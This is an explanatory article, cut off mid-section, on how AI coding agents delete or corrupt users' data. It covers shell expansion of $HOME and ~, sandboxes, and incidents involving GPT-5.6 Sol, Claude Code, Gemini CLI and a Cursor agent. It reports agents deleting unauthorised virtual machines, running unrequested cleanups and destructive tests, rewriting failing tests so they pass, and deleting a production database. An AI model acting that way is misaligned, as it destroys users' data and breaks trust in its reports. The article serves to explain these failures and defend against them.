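# Mistaken actions by AI agents on live computers: wrong results, side effects and lost data

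## How a language model's text becomes a change on a computer

An AI agent is a language model run by a program that lets it use tools, step by step, to carry out a task. While a chatbot returns text for the user to act on, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can open and edit files, run commands and contact online services from the user's own machine. People use agents to write software, administer computers, analyse data and organise documents.

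Usually the user gets what they asked for, but sometimes the agent deletes, overwrites or quietly alters something nobody mentioned. In July 2026, mistakes of this sort erased users' home folders. They happen in ordinary use, when the user has an honest purpose and nobody is attacking the machine. Deliberate misuse and attacks, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or a file for the agent to follow, are separate problems with separate defences. One everyday request, "clean up this folder", shows where an ordinary mistake can occur.

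### From the sentence to a tool call

The user types the sentence into the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The harness puts other text in front of the sentence before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex adds: definitions of the available tools, a description of the current permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and a short note giving the current folder and the user's shell (the program that interprets typed commands and passes them to the operating system).

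The note gives the folder's path, which is the written address of a file or folder. Bolin's example is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`. It starts at the top of the disk, goes through `mbolin`, the home folder that holds one user's documents, settings and projects, and ends at a single project inside that folder. At this stage the model has the folder's address but no list of its contents.

The model receives all this as tokens, integers that stand for fragments of text. From them it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole command is therefore a product:

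P(command | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Each factor depends only on the trained model and the text so far. If nothing in that text indicates that the subfolder `old` holds the only copy of a thesis, that fact cannot make the model less likely to write a command that deletes `old`. Because the draw normally involves chance, the same request can produce a harmless command on one run and a harmful one on the next. A success rate over many runs is therefore only an average.

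"Clean up" is also ambiguous, since the user has not said what counts as rubbish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a similar phrase, "clean the folder", as an example of a simple instruction that can mask dangerous operations, such as `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them, and `git clean -xfd`. Git records successive versions of a project, and `git clean -xfd` deletes every file in the folder that Git does not track, including files the user has told Git to ignore. Ignored files often include passwords, local databases and bulky data, and the project's history holds no copy of them.

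A model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, run a command or contact a service. For the folder, a sensible first call would request `ls -la`, which lists the contents. In Codex, such a call specifies the tool (`shell`), the command and the folder to run it in. The call is still only text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

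### The harness, the shell and the disk

The harness reads the tool call, applies any checks its makers and the user have set up, and passes the command to the shell. Anthropic's *Bash tool* gives an example in which a user wants a list of the Python files in a folder. The model produces `ls *.py`, and the application runs the command and returns two file names to the model as new text. The model then either requests another command or answers.

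This cycle is called the agent loop. According to Bolin, the harness appends every tool call and its output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. One request can take hundreds of rounds, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, so when the prompt nears that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If a user began with "leave the invoices alone", that instruction may no longer be in the prompt an hour later.

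Suppose the listing shows `build`, `old` and `notes.txt`, and the model produces `rm -rf build old`. Before running the command, the shell replaces any `*` with the names of matching files and `~` with the path of the home folder. It also treats a space outside quotation marks as the gap between two names, as in `build old`. A small punctuation mistake can therefore change which files a command deletes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mentions an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. The command lacked the extra character that would have told the shell to take the name literally, so it deleted the user's home folder.

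The `rm` program has few safeguards. According to its GNU coreutils manual, *rm(1)*, the option `-r` removes folders and their contents, and `-f` suppresses every prompt. By default, `rm` refuses to remove `/`, the top of the disk, or any path whose last part is `.` or `..`, but it gives a home folder no such protection. Without `-f`, it asks before removing write-protected files, but only when its input comes from a terminal. The minimal harness that Anthropic publishes as an example sends commands to the shell through a pipe from another program, so this prompt would not appear.

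For each file, `rm` requests an operation called unlink from the operating system, which removes the file's name from the disk. Once no other name refers to the file and no program has it open, its space can be reused. Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)* lists the reasons the request can be refused: the process lacks write access to the folder, the path does not exist, the disk is read-only, and a dozen or so others. None of them concerns whether anyone intended the deletion. The operating system also can't easily distinguish an agent's deletion from the user's, because a local agent normally runs with the user's privileges and makes the same request.

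When `rm` succeeds, it prints nothing, so the model gets back the same empty result whether `old` held rubbish or the thesis. The model may then write a closing message saying that the folder is now tidy. An error such as "Permission denied" would have entered the prompt as new text, but a valid command with the wrong target produces no error.

### Why deleted files skip the recycle bin

Someone who deletes a file with the mouse can usually recover it, because the desktop software provides a trash can. The specification for trash cans on Linux desktops (Ramendik, Faure and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "trashing" a file, which moves it to a special folder, from "erasing" it, which unlinks it. When a file is trashed, a small text file records its original location and the date. If the desktop program cannot trash a file, the specification forbids it to erase the file without the user's confirmation.

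`rm` erases. It calls unlink directly and moves nothing anywhere, though its manual allows that someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents. Windows has the same split. A file on the hard disk goes to the Recycle Bin when the user deletes it in the ordinary way, according to Microsoft's *Delete a file*, while Microsoft's *del*, the page for the equivalent typed command, carries a warning that the user cannot retrieve the file. (On a network location the ordinary way destroys the file too.)

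Moving unwanted files to a trash folder is safer than deleting them with `rm`. *Remove files and folders in the Linux terminal*, a guide for beginners, suggests creating a folder called Trash and moving files there with `mv`. The Linux specification also allows command-line programs to use the desktop's own trash can. But the model has to generate one of these commands instead of `rm`, or somebody has to set up the machine to run something else in place of `rm`.

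### File tools and shell commands

Most harnesses let the model access files through either file tools built into the harness or a shell tool. When the model requests an edit through a built-in tool, the request specifies the exact file and operation, so the harness can refuse, ask the user or save a copy before anything changes. The shell tool accepts any command. Agents need it because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations, and no harness maker can foresee every program a project depends on. But with a shell command, the harness can inspect only the command's text, and another program produces the effects.

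Mistakes made through shell commands are harder to undo than those made through file tools. Before Claude Code's file tools edit a file, the harness saves a snapshot that the user can restore later. According to Anthropic's page on these restore points, they do not track files changed by shell commands. Anthropic's more recent glossary says that restoring can also reverse a shell command's changes to a file if the file tools had already edited that file in the same conversation. If the agent ran `rm -rf old` on files it had never edited, there would be no snapshot to restore them from.

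Harness makers can try to screen the commands themselves. Anthropic's example code permits nine commands and rejects the rest. `rm` is not among the nine. `find`, which searches for files, is, and `find . -delete` would pass the check as written and delete everything under the current folder. Anthropic is candid about this, calling the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary", and recommends running the whole session inside a container or a virtual machine. I̶t̶ ̶

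would take a very long list to block deletion by name instead: Zhong and colleagues cite `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`, and there are many more.

### Sandboxes, approval prompts and full access

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and services a command can reach, however the command is written. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent in Codex's default mode can edit files within the current workspace, and the same limits apply to any program that a command starts. When a task needs to go beyond these limits, the harness shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Codex's full access mode turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, and commands then run with all the user's permissions.

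For the clean-up request, the sandbox limits how far a mistake can spread. It would stop a stray `~` in the command from affecting the home folder, whereas full access mode would not. But if the folder being cleaned up is the workspace, the sandbox allows `rm -rf old`. Tighter limits can interfere with package managers and other everyday tools that need to write outside the project. When a command fails for that reason, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox.

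Commands can also reach other computers. Companies keep a production system, which users depend on, apart from a staging system, a copy for trying things out. (Staging changes has a different meaning, which is holding an agent's edits apart from the real files until the user accepts them.) One word in an address or one password in a settings file may be all that determines which system a command reaches. Claude Code's restore points do not cover databases or other remote systems. Recovery there depends on a backup, which is a separate copy of the data, or on a snapshot that someone took beforehand, and a snapshot on the same disk can be lost along with the original.

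### Three kinds of failure

A wrong result is the most familiar kind of mistake. For example, a user asks for a working program, some of its automatic tests fail, and the agent rewrites the tests so that they pass. Zhong and colleagues found several reports of this. The program is still broken, but the damage is in what the user asked for, so a careful reader has some chance of finding it.

An unwanted side effect is a change to files, data or services beyond that result. In another report from the same collection, an agent was installing an MCP server, an add-on that connects agents to outside tools and data. The agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, so the user lost the configurations and access tokens for all their servers. Checking only whether the new add-on worked would not have revealed the loss.

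The third kind is corruption or deletion of data, which can overlap with the other two, as the settings file shows. One agent, asked to archive files, deleted them. An action that deletes or overwrites data is a destructive action, whether or not anyone can undo it. Corruption leaves the file in place with the wrong contents. Zhong and colleagues describe agents replacing real content with generated data, or source code with placeholder stubs. Corruption is silent if neither the agent nor the user notices it at the time. A few altered figures in a spreadsheet are harder to notice than a missing folder, because the spreadsheet still opens normally. The next backup then copies the altered figures.

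## How GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders in July 2026

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, and programmers began to run the largest, Sol, as an agent in Codex. Within a week, three developers had publicly reported that Sol had deleted files or data that were not part of the tasks they had given it. OpenAI traced most of the lost files to a small error involving the `$HOME` variable. That error does not account for everything the users reported. OpenAI had also described a broader problem with the model before its general release.

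### What OpenAI measured before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, came out on 26 June, when only a small group of partners had access to GPT-5.6. Its summary warns that the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond the user's intent, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeated the warning on release day. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to overeagerness and to the model reading instructions loosely, treating an action as allowed unless someone has "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" it.

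To measure the tendency, OpenAI took recordings of its own staff's coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same point. Running real commands would have changed real systems, so another model simulated the tools' replies, using a copy of the code from the time of the session. The simulation was fairly convincing. A judge model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time. A monitoring model then graded the last turn of each continuation from 0 to 4, relying on the reasoning the tested model had written before acting.

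Level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading passwords to unapproved services. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol reach it. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

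The card presents its rates in a chart. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the preview card, thezvi read the rate for circumventing restrictions alone as about 0.25%, or one graded turn in 400. The total rate for level 3 must be at least that high.

This figure is a share of graded turns, and a long job can contain many turns, so it is not the chance that a particular user will lose files. It also comes from the work of OpenAI's own staff, who often run the model at its highest reasoning settings, where OpenAI suspects that greater persistence makes the problem worse. OpenAI recommends treating the results as a signal about risk inside the company. Because the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, it could miss mistakes where the reasoning describes a harmless deletion but the command does something else.

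The card's clearest example of overreach involves virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a larger one. A user had authorised Sol to delete three of them, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are working copies of a project's files. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 may have been lost. The account involves no typing error or misread symbol.

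OpenAI found that the effect could be stronger when the standing instructions told the model to be persistent. It advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long jobs. Sol had scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting users' data.

### Three reports in the first week

Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up OthersideAI, lost most of his Mac's home folder on Friday 10 July, the day after the release. He was using Ultra mode, in which Sol coordinates several sub-agents. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, OpenAI had invited him to use it, and the session had been running for an hour and 21 minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a cleanup task in which a sub-agent responsible for review reportedly expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, a command to delete the whole home folder. Shumer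 stopped the command before it finished.

Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos posted that Sol had deleted his entire production database. Hyrax reports that the database belonged to a side project, not his employer. In the screenshot he published, Sol's explanation was that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Sol correctly finished a task for the third developer, Joey Kudish, and then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered using his backups.

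All three accounts come from the users themselves, and two rest partly on screenshots of the agent's output. The Indian Express cautioned at the time that there was no statistically reliable evidence against the model, because many other things can influence how an AI system behaves. OpenAI soon confirmed that its model had deleted the home folders by mistake.

### How a shell replaces `$HOME` with a path

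Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post on X on 16 July (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, without the sandbox or automated review of risky commands. He said the model would try to override `$HOME` to define a temporary folder and then delete `$HOME` itself, which he called "an honest mistake".

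`HOME` is an environment variable, a named piece of text that programs receive when they start. On a Mac, its value for a user called anna is normally `/Users/anna`. When the shell finds `$HOME` in a command, it substitutes this value before starting the program, so `rm` receives `/Users/anna` exactly as if someone had typed it.

There are ordinary reasons to change the variable for a while. Many programs keep their settings in whatever folder `HOME` points to, so a programmer can test one without disturbing the real settings by pointing `HOME` at an empty folder first. The following commands are an invented illustration, since Sottiaux's post describes the error without quoting any:

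```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
mkdir -p "$HOME"
./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME`, the second creates the temporary folder, the third runs the tests and the fourth cleans up. If a single shell runs all four, the last line deletes `/tmp/test-home`, as intended. But the agent might send the first three lines in one tool call and the fourth in another, and the harness might start a new shell for each call. The changed value is then lost when the first shell exits. The second shell starts with the original value, so the fourth line deletes `/Users/anna`. The model's prompt still contains the line that set `HOME` to the temporary folder, and nothing in the prompt shows that the setting no longer applies.

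The deletion can also go wrong within one line. In `HOME=/tmp/test-home rm -rf "$HOME"`, the shell fills in `$HOME` with the old value before it applies the new one, so `rm` again receives the real home folder. The double quotes don't prevent this, because the shell still substitutes variables inside them.

It is unclear which variant, if any, matches Shumer's case. The reported command contains the full path, so either the record shows the command after the shell filled in the path, or the model wrote out the path itself.

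### Other small errors in paths

Other agents have deleted home folders because of the tilde, `~`, which the shell also replaces with the home folder's path. The shell does this only at the start of a word and outside quotation marks, so `mkdir "~"` creates a folder named `~`. Running `rm -rf ~` to remove that folder deletes the home folder instead, whereas `rm -rf ./~` removes the right one. The agent that Zhong and colleagues mention made this mistake when it tried to delete a file named `~`.

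A stray tilde in a list of folders can do as much damage. Willison (2025) quotes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, with which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac in December 2025. The first three items look like ordinary project folders, but the fourth is the home folder, which `rm` deletes like any other item on the list. A user skimming the command in an approval prompt could easily miss the last two characters.

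On Windows, a backslash separates the folders in a path, and a backslash on its own means the top of the current drive. In bash, a common shell on Linux, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text. PowerShell, a shell that comes with Windows, uses a backtick instead. If a PowerShell command follows bash's rule, the backslash stays in the command as an ordinary character, and the next program may treat it as a path. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* reports that a PowerShell script meant to clear out temporary Python folders erased the drive because of one misplaced backslash.

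Some data losses on Windows are less clearly explained. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they asked an earlier Codex model to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, and it began deleting the whole C: drive. The user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared for certain files, and lost 700 GB in total.

Bash can also run text that nobody meant as a command. It runs whatever is between two backticks and inserts the output, even inside double quotes. Technical writers also use backticks to mark commands they are only mentioning. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from 4 August in which a Codex user on Windows asked the agent to audit the files of previous sessions. One file contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. Bash ran this text as code, and the user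 lost their home folder.

Anthropic's Claude has also deleted a home directory because of a problem with variables. Borecraft's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the cause as a "variable collision", which presumably means that one name was used for two purposes.

### The slip over `$HOME` and the lost database

According to Sottiaux's explanation, GPT-5.6 was taking a reasonable step, removing a temporary folder after a job, but its command deleted the wrong folder. The system card's warning is about steps that the user never authorised, which can be a problem even when the command itself is correct.

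In Lemos's case, Sol ran tests that emptied the database's tables. The report does not involve a home folder, so the mistake with `$HOME` does not explain the loss. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Sol ran the tests unprompted, which fits the overreach OpenAI had described. The tests probably also ran against the wrong database. Integration tests check a program together with the services it depends on, such as a database, and they often empty the tables first so that every run starts from the same state. This is routine on a test database, but if the settings contain the address of the production system, the same tests erase live data.

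The evidence for this reading is weak, though. The model generated the phrase about "destructive integration tests" after the event, and models can give plausible but wrong explanations. A log of the commands and the database address they used would be better evidence.

In Kudish's case, the agent ran a cleanup he had not asked for, and ran it in the wrong place. Either fault alone would have done less harm. An unrequested cleanup of the right temporary folder might have gone unnoticed, and a wrong path matters little if nothing is deleted.

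A check that recognises `/Users/anna` as a home folder and blocks its deletion would catch every variant of the slip. It would not have helped the owner of virtual machine 6, because the only sign that it was the wrong machine was in the user's request, not in the machine's name.

### Full access mode and the users' answer

OpenAI mainly defended itself by saying that most of the deletions happened with the safeguards off. Vaughan's article on Sol goes further, stating that none of the reported deletions occurred behind Codex's sandbox or its approval prompts. Shumer acknowledged that he had been using full access mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, besides the workspace boundary, commands have no network access by default. These limits would have stopped both a stray `rm -rf /Users/anna` and a connection to a database on another machine, unless the user had approved them.

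This is good evidence that the sandbox works, but it does much less to explain why the deletions began with this model. Lemos wrote that nothing like it had happened to him with any other model. Before he lost his own database, he had defended GPT-5.6 in an internal discussion and blamed Shumer's loss on the permissions Shumer had granted, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Register.

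The users reply that the safer modes get in the way of ordinary work. Another participant in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* turned on full access because the sandboxed agent "couldn't create any files without running python scripts". This worked well for a day, and then 240 GB of files disappeared. Four recovery tools failed to restore them in usable form.

OpenAI largely concedes the point on its alignment blog, under the heading "Approval friction harms security". The default restrictions frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, so people switch to full access. The advice to supervise the agent has a similar problem. As thezvi remarked of the system card, users are increasingly not supervising the work, and "That's the whole idea." Someone who has to watch Ultra mode and its sub-agents for 81 minutes gains little from delegating the job.

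Sottiaux did not leave the blame with the users. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes part of his post, in which he wrote that this was "of course not how we want the system to behave", even in full access mode with no review. He also described the incidents as extremely rare, but did not give a number of sessions to compare with the handful of reports.

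### The fixes reported in August

In July Sottiaux had promised a detailed post-mortem. He had also promised that OpenAI would update the developer message (the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request), steer more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness.

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises Sottiaux's later account, which broadly confirms the July explanation. The agent reused system variables such as `$HOME` in commands for temporary cleanup, and these commands acted on users' actual folders. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (20 August 2026) likewise describes a cleanup routine meant only for temporary folders.

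OpenAI's first change was to instruct Codex not to reuse system variables. In the invented example above, suppose the agent had stored the temporary folder's path in a new variable, `scratch`, and the second shell had lost it. The shell replaces a variable that has no value with an empty string, so `rm -rf "$scratch"` would have deleted nothing. Reusing `HOME` is dangerous because it nearly always has a value, and that value is the path to the folder that holds the user's own files. A new name doesn't prevent every accidental deletion, however. If `scratch` is empty, `rm -rf "$scratch"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which targets everything at the top of the disk.

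Such an instruction is also only text in the prompt, so it makes the bad command less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI therefore strengthened the automated checks on high-risk deletion commands too, and these apply whatever the model writes. Finally, OpenAI added safety training to discourage destructive actions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's behaviour. Of the three changes, this one is the most likely to help in cases like the virtual machines, where the path was not the problem.

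A Codex user has since complained of overreach by a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in a report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, filed under the name lasertiger. Systemd is the program that starts and supervises the others on most Linux servers, and containers are isolated packages in which many servers run applications. The user had asked only for a reboot and put the cost at more than $10,000.

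## How clearing a test copy deleted 48,000 original files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their working files while clearing out an old test folder, as its job required. The test folder contained links to the folders that held those files, and the agent's script followed the links. The script had the correct path to the test folder, whereas GPT-5.6 deleted home folders because its commands pointed to the wrong place.

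The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, described the loss in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* quotes the developer's reaction from an archived copy: "This can't be real". The news reports all rely on this one post, so the figures are the developer's own. *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz with more technical detail than most, cites published logs showing that the deletion took 103 seconds.

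### A test copy made partly of links

The agent had eleven repairs to make to the developer's software, which analysed historical data on stock options. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it was told to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the test environment that held the copies.

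The project's script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh an existing mirror in place, so the agent wrote a separate script to clear the old mirror. That mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files, which were meant to be deleted, and 614 junctions.

A junction is a Windows folder with no contents of its own. It stores the address of another folder on the same computer, and a program that opens the junction gets the other folder's contents. Junctions save disk space, which may be why a mirror of a large data collection had so many. In this small invented example, the arrow marks a junction:

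```
C:\options\
    live\                        the working files
        prices\
            march.csv            the only copy
    mirror\                      the test copy
        test.py                  an ordinary file
        prices\  -->  C:\options\live\prices\
```

A script that empties `mirror` first lists its contents, which are `test.py` and `prices`. It deletes `test.py`. Since `prices` looks like a folder, the script then lists the contents of `C:\options\mirror\prices`, and Windows follows the junction and returns `march.csv`. The script deletes `C:\options\mirror\prices\march.csv`. This path starts with the mirror's address, but the file is in `live`. Every path in the script's log would look as if it belonged to the test copy.

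The safe way to remove a junction is to delete the link without opening it. In the example, running `rmdir prices` inside `mirror` does this and leaves `live\prices` untouched.

The agent's script had a safeguard against links, but the reports disagree about why it failed. According to volny.centrum.cz, the script was written in Python and avoided symbolic links, which are a different kind of pointer from junctions. Python's usual test for symbolic links, `os.path.islink`, returns "false" for a junction, and a separate test for junctions was added only in Python 3.12. According to TechRadar's first report, the safeguard covered only the top level of the mirror, which would leave any links deeper down unchecked. One script could easily have both faults, in which case fixing only one would not have been enough.

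In total the script deleted 55,550 files, or about 540 a second. A user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files. The agent found the damage itself and wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

The deletion also removed `.git/objects`, `.git/refs` and `.git/logs` from the project's Git repository. Because `.git/objects` holds the contents of every saved version, the files could not be restored from Git. The index, a single file that lists what Git tracks, survived with 7,221 paths in it. The mirror may have copied single files but linked whole subfolders, which would explain why the folders were deleted and the index was not, though this explanation isn't in any of the reports.

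The post drew more than 1,400 comments in five days, and most blamed the developer for having no remote copy. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) makes the same point more gently, saying that a repository stored alongside the files is not an independent backup because one operation can destroy both. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, nobody has published a definite figure for how many files the developer recovered.

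A remote copy would have made the accident much less damaging but would not have prevented it. The developer had also sensibly asked for work on copies only, but the junctions undid that precaution before the agent deleted anything. In the example, a test that wrote new figures to `mirror\prices` would have changed the live prices.

### The folder that Gemini CLI did not find

An earlier loss, which the AI Incident Database dates to 21 July 2025, happened while Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Claude Code with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into another folder, `anuraag_xyz project`. That second folder apparently did not exist, which led to the loss.

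The agent could not rename the folder it was running in, so it tried to create a new one a level up with `mkdir`, which makes folders. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move every file there (`..` means the folder above the current one). According to *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (AI Incident Database, 2025), `mkdir` had failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

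According to Gupta, what followed happened because `move` puts a file in the destination folder only if that folder exists, and otherwise treats the destination as a new name for the file. With three files, `a.txt` would be renamed `anuraag_xyz project`, `b.txt` would then replace it under the same name, and `c.txt` would replace that, leaving only the last file. When Gupta asked for his files back, the agent searched for them without success and finally wrote, "I have lost your data." Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment, according to Slashdot.

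This widely repeated account of the overwriting is probably wrong in at least one respect. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked and had used AI to help produce the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, one reader pointed out that `move` stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when it is given several files and no destination folder. The help text in Computer Hope's *Move command* also mentions renaming only for a single file. Another reader noted that the overwriting should have left one file named `anuraag_xyz project`, but the agent's later listing did not include it.

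Other Windows defaults are also evidence against Gupta's sequence. According to Microsoft, `move` asks before it overwrites a file unless it runs from a batch script, though an agent's harness might run commands that way. For PowerShell, Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes only the first half of the sequence, in which the first file takes the missing folder's name. The next file produces an error instead of replacing the first.

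The full sequence can happen when a program moves files one at a time. QNX's *mv* states that the equivalent Unix command overwrites an existing file without warning by default. A loop that moves each file to a missing folder with a separate `mv` command would overwrite each file with the next and leave only the last.

It is unclear where Gupta's files went. One reader suspected that the move had worked and that the agent then looked for the new folder in the wrong place. Gemini CLI could not check, because its restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. It was also guessing when it said that `mkdir` had "likely" failed.

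### A suitable command for the wrong disk

A command's effect depends partly on the state of the disk. An agent's assumptions about that state come from the text in its prompt. The cleanup script would have been correct if the mirror had contained only copies, and `move *` would have been correct if the folder had existed.

Rereading the command is therefore a poor defence. Someone looking for a stray `~` can see it on the line, but in the mirror case the script relied on a wrong assumption that no line stated. A reviewer who shared that assumption would have approved the script.

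The wrong assumption can also be vague. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, traces a loss to one line of the agent's reasoning: "the build folder may not have been fully cleared." The agent started deleting whole folders without checking whether it had been. Within two or three seconds, it had deleted months of work and the library it needed for its next step.

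### Checks and what they miss

The easiest check is whether the previous command succeeded. Every command returns a number when it ends, with zero for success, and an agent that stopped after a failed `mkdir` would never have run `move`. But a command can return zero without doing what was intended. In the same Hacker News discussion, a reader ran `mv a ../notexist`, with no folder of that name, and got zero because renaming the file was a valid operation. The number also has to reach the model, and another reader had seen harnesses that did not pass on whether a command had failed.

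Checking that the new folder existed before moving anything into it would have caught more, and Gupta's analysis criticised Gemini CLI for omitting this step. The check is not always possible or conclusive, because an agent confined to one folder may be unable to look in the folder above, and a listed name may belong to a file or a junction instead of an ordinary folder.

A better option is to write the command so that it fails if the assumption is false. A Windows user in the discussion added a backslash to the destination, as in `move 1 ..\1\`, and the command reported that it could not find the path and had moved 0 files. On Linux, `mv -t` also fails unless the destination is an existing folder, but the model still has to choose this form.

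A list of the files to be deleted from the mirror would have helped, mainly because of its length. The agent had reason to expect about 7,300 files, so a list of 55,550 should have stopped it. Reading the paths would have helped less, since every one would have started with the mirror's address. If the program that made the list skipped junctions and the program that deleted files followed them, the list would have shown only 7,332 files that were safe to delete, and the script would still have deleted the originals. Trying the script on a second copy of the mirror would have been no safer if that copy kept the junctions.

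Resolving links comes closest to addressing the actual problem. Python's `os.path.realpath` follows any links in a path and returns the file's real location, so `C:\options\mirror\prices\march.csv` becomes `C:\options\live\prices\march.csv`. A script that refuses to delete anything whose real location is outside `mirror` would have stopped at that file. The script has to check every item, though, because the top folder itself resolves to the expected location. The check can't detect hard links, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and has no target to resolve. Deleting one name leaves the file intact under the other, but editing the file in place under either name changes the only copy.

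A file's location also doesn't show whether anyone needs it. *Agent Git worktrees eat your disk; residue-cli clears safe ones* describes a test with a worktree like those that agents often leave behind. The worktree contained a `.env` file, which typically holds passwords, and Git was set to ignore the file. `git status` listed no changes, and Git's own removal command, which normally refuses to delete unsaved work, deleted the worktree and the `.env` file with it.

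The author's tool, residue-cli, therefore keeps any worktree containing ignored files that it can't identify as replaceable. It also keeps a worktree if a check doesn't finish. This is sensible, but users short of disk space will be tempted to override the tool when it finds nothing to delete. On the author's own project, it found 14.8 GB of worktrees and classified none of them as safe to delete. One worktree failed only because of a `.cargo` folder that the tool could not classify.

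The state can also change between the check and the command. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, spikelab describes ten agent sessions using one Git repository at once. Git replaces its index by renaming a temporary file, and spikelab thinks one session happened to check for the index while it was missing, then created a new one containing a single file. A commit, or saved version, made from that index would record every other file as deleted, and spikelab had set up Claude Code to commit automatically when a session ended. residue-cli repeats all its checks immediately before each removal, which reduces the time in which such changes can happen but doesn't eliminate it.

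A safety check can work correctly and still fail to prevent data loss. Claude deleted a 700 GB home folder while testing a deletion safeguard, according to Tom's Hardware. The safeguard correctly identified the folder as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step then reused the variable that held the folder's path and deleted the folder.

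## How an agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company Railway stored the database, whereas the files in the mirror had been on the developer's own disk. The agent reached the database with one request over the internet.

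The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He wrote it before he had his data back, and Railway disputes parts of it.

### From a staging task to a live volume

The agent was doing routine work on PocketOS's staging system when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that one program rejected the password or key another had sent. The usual fix is to correct the credential or ask someone for the right one. The agent instead tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

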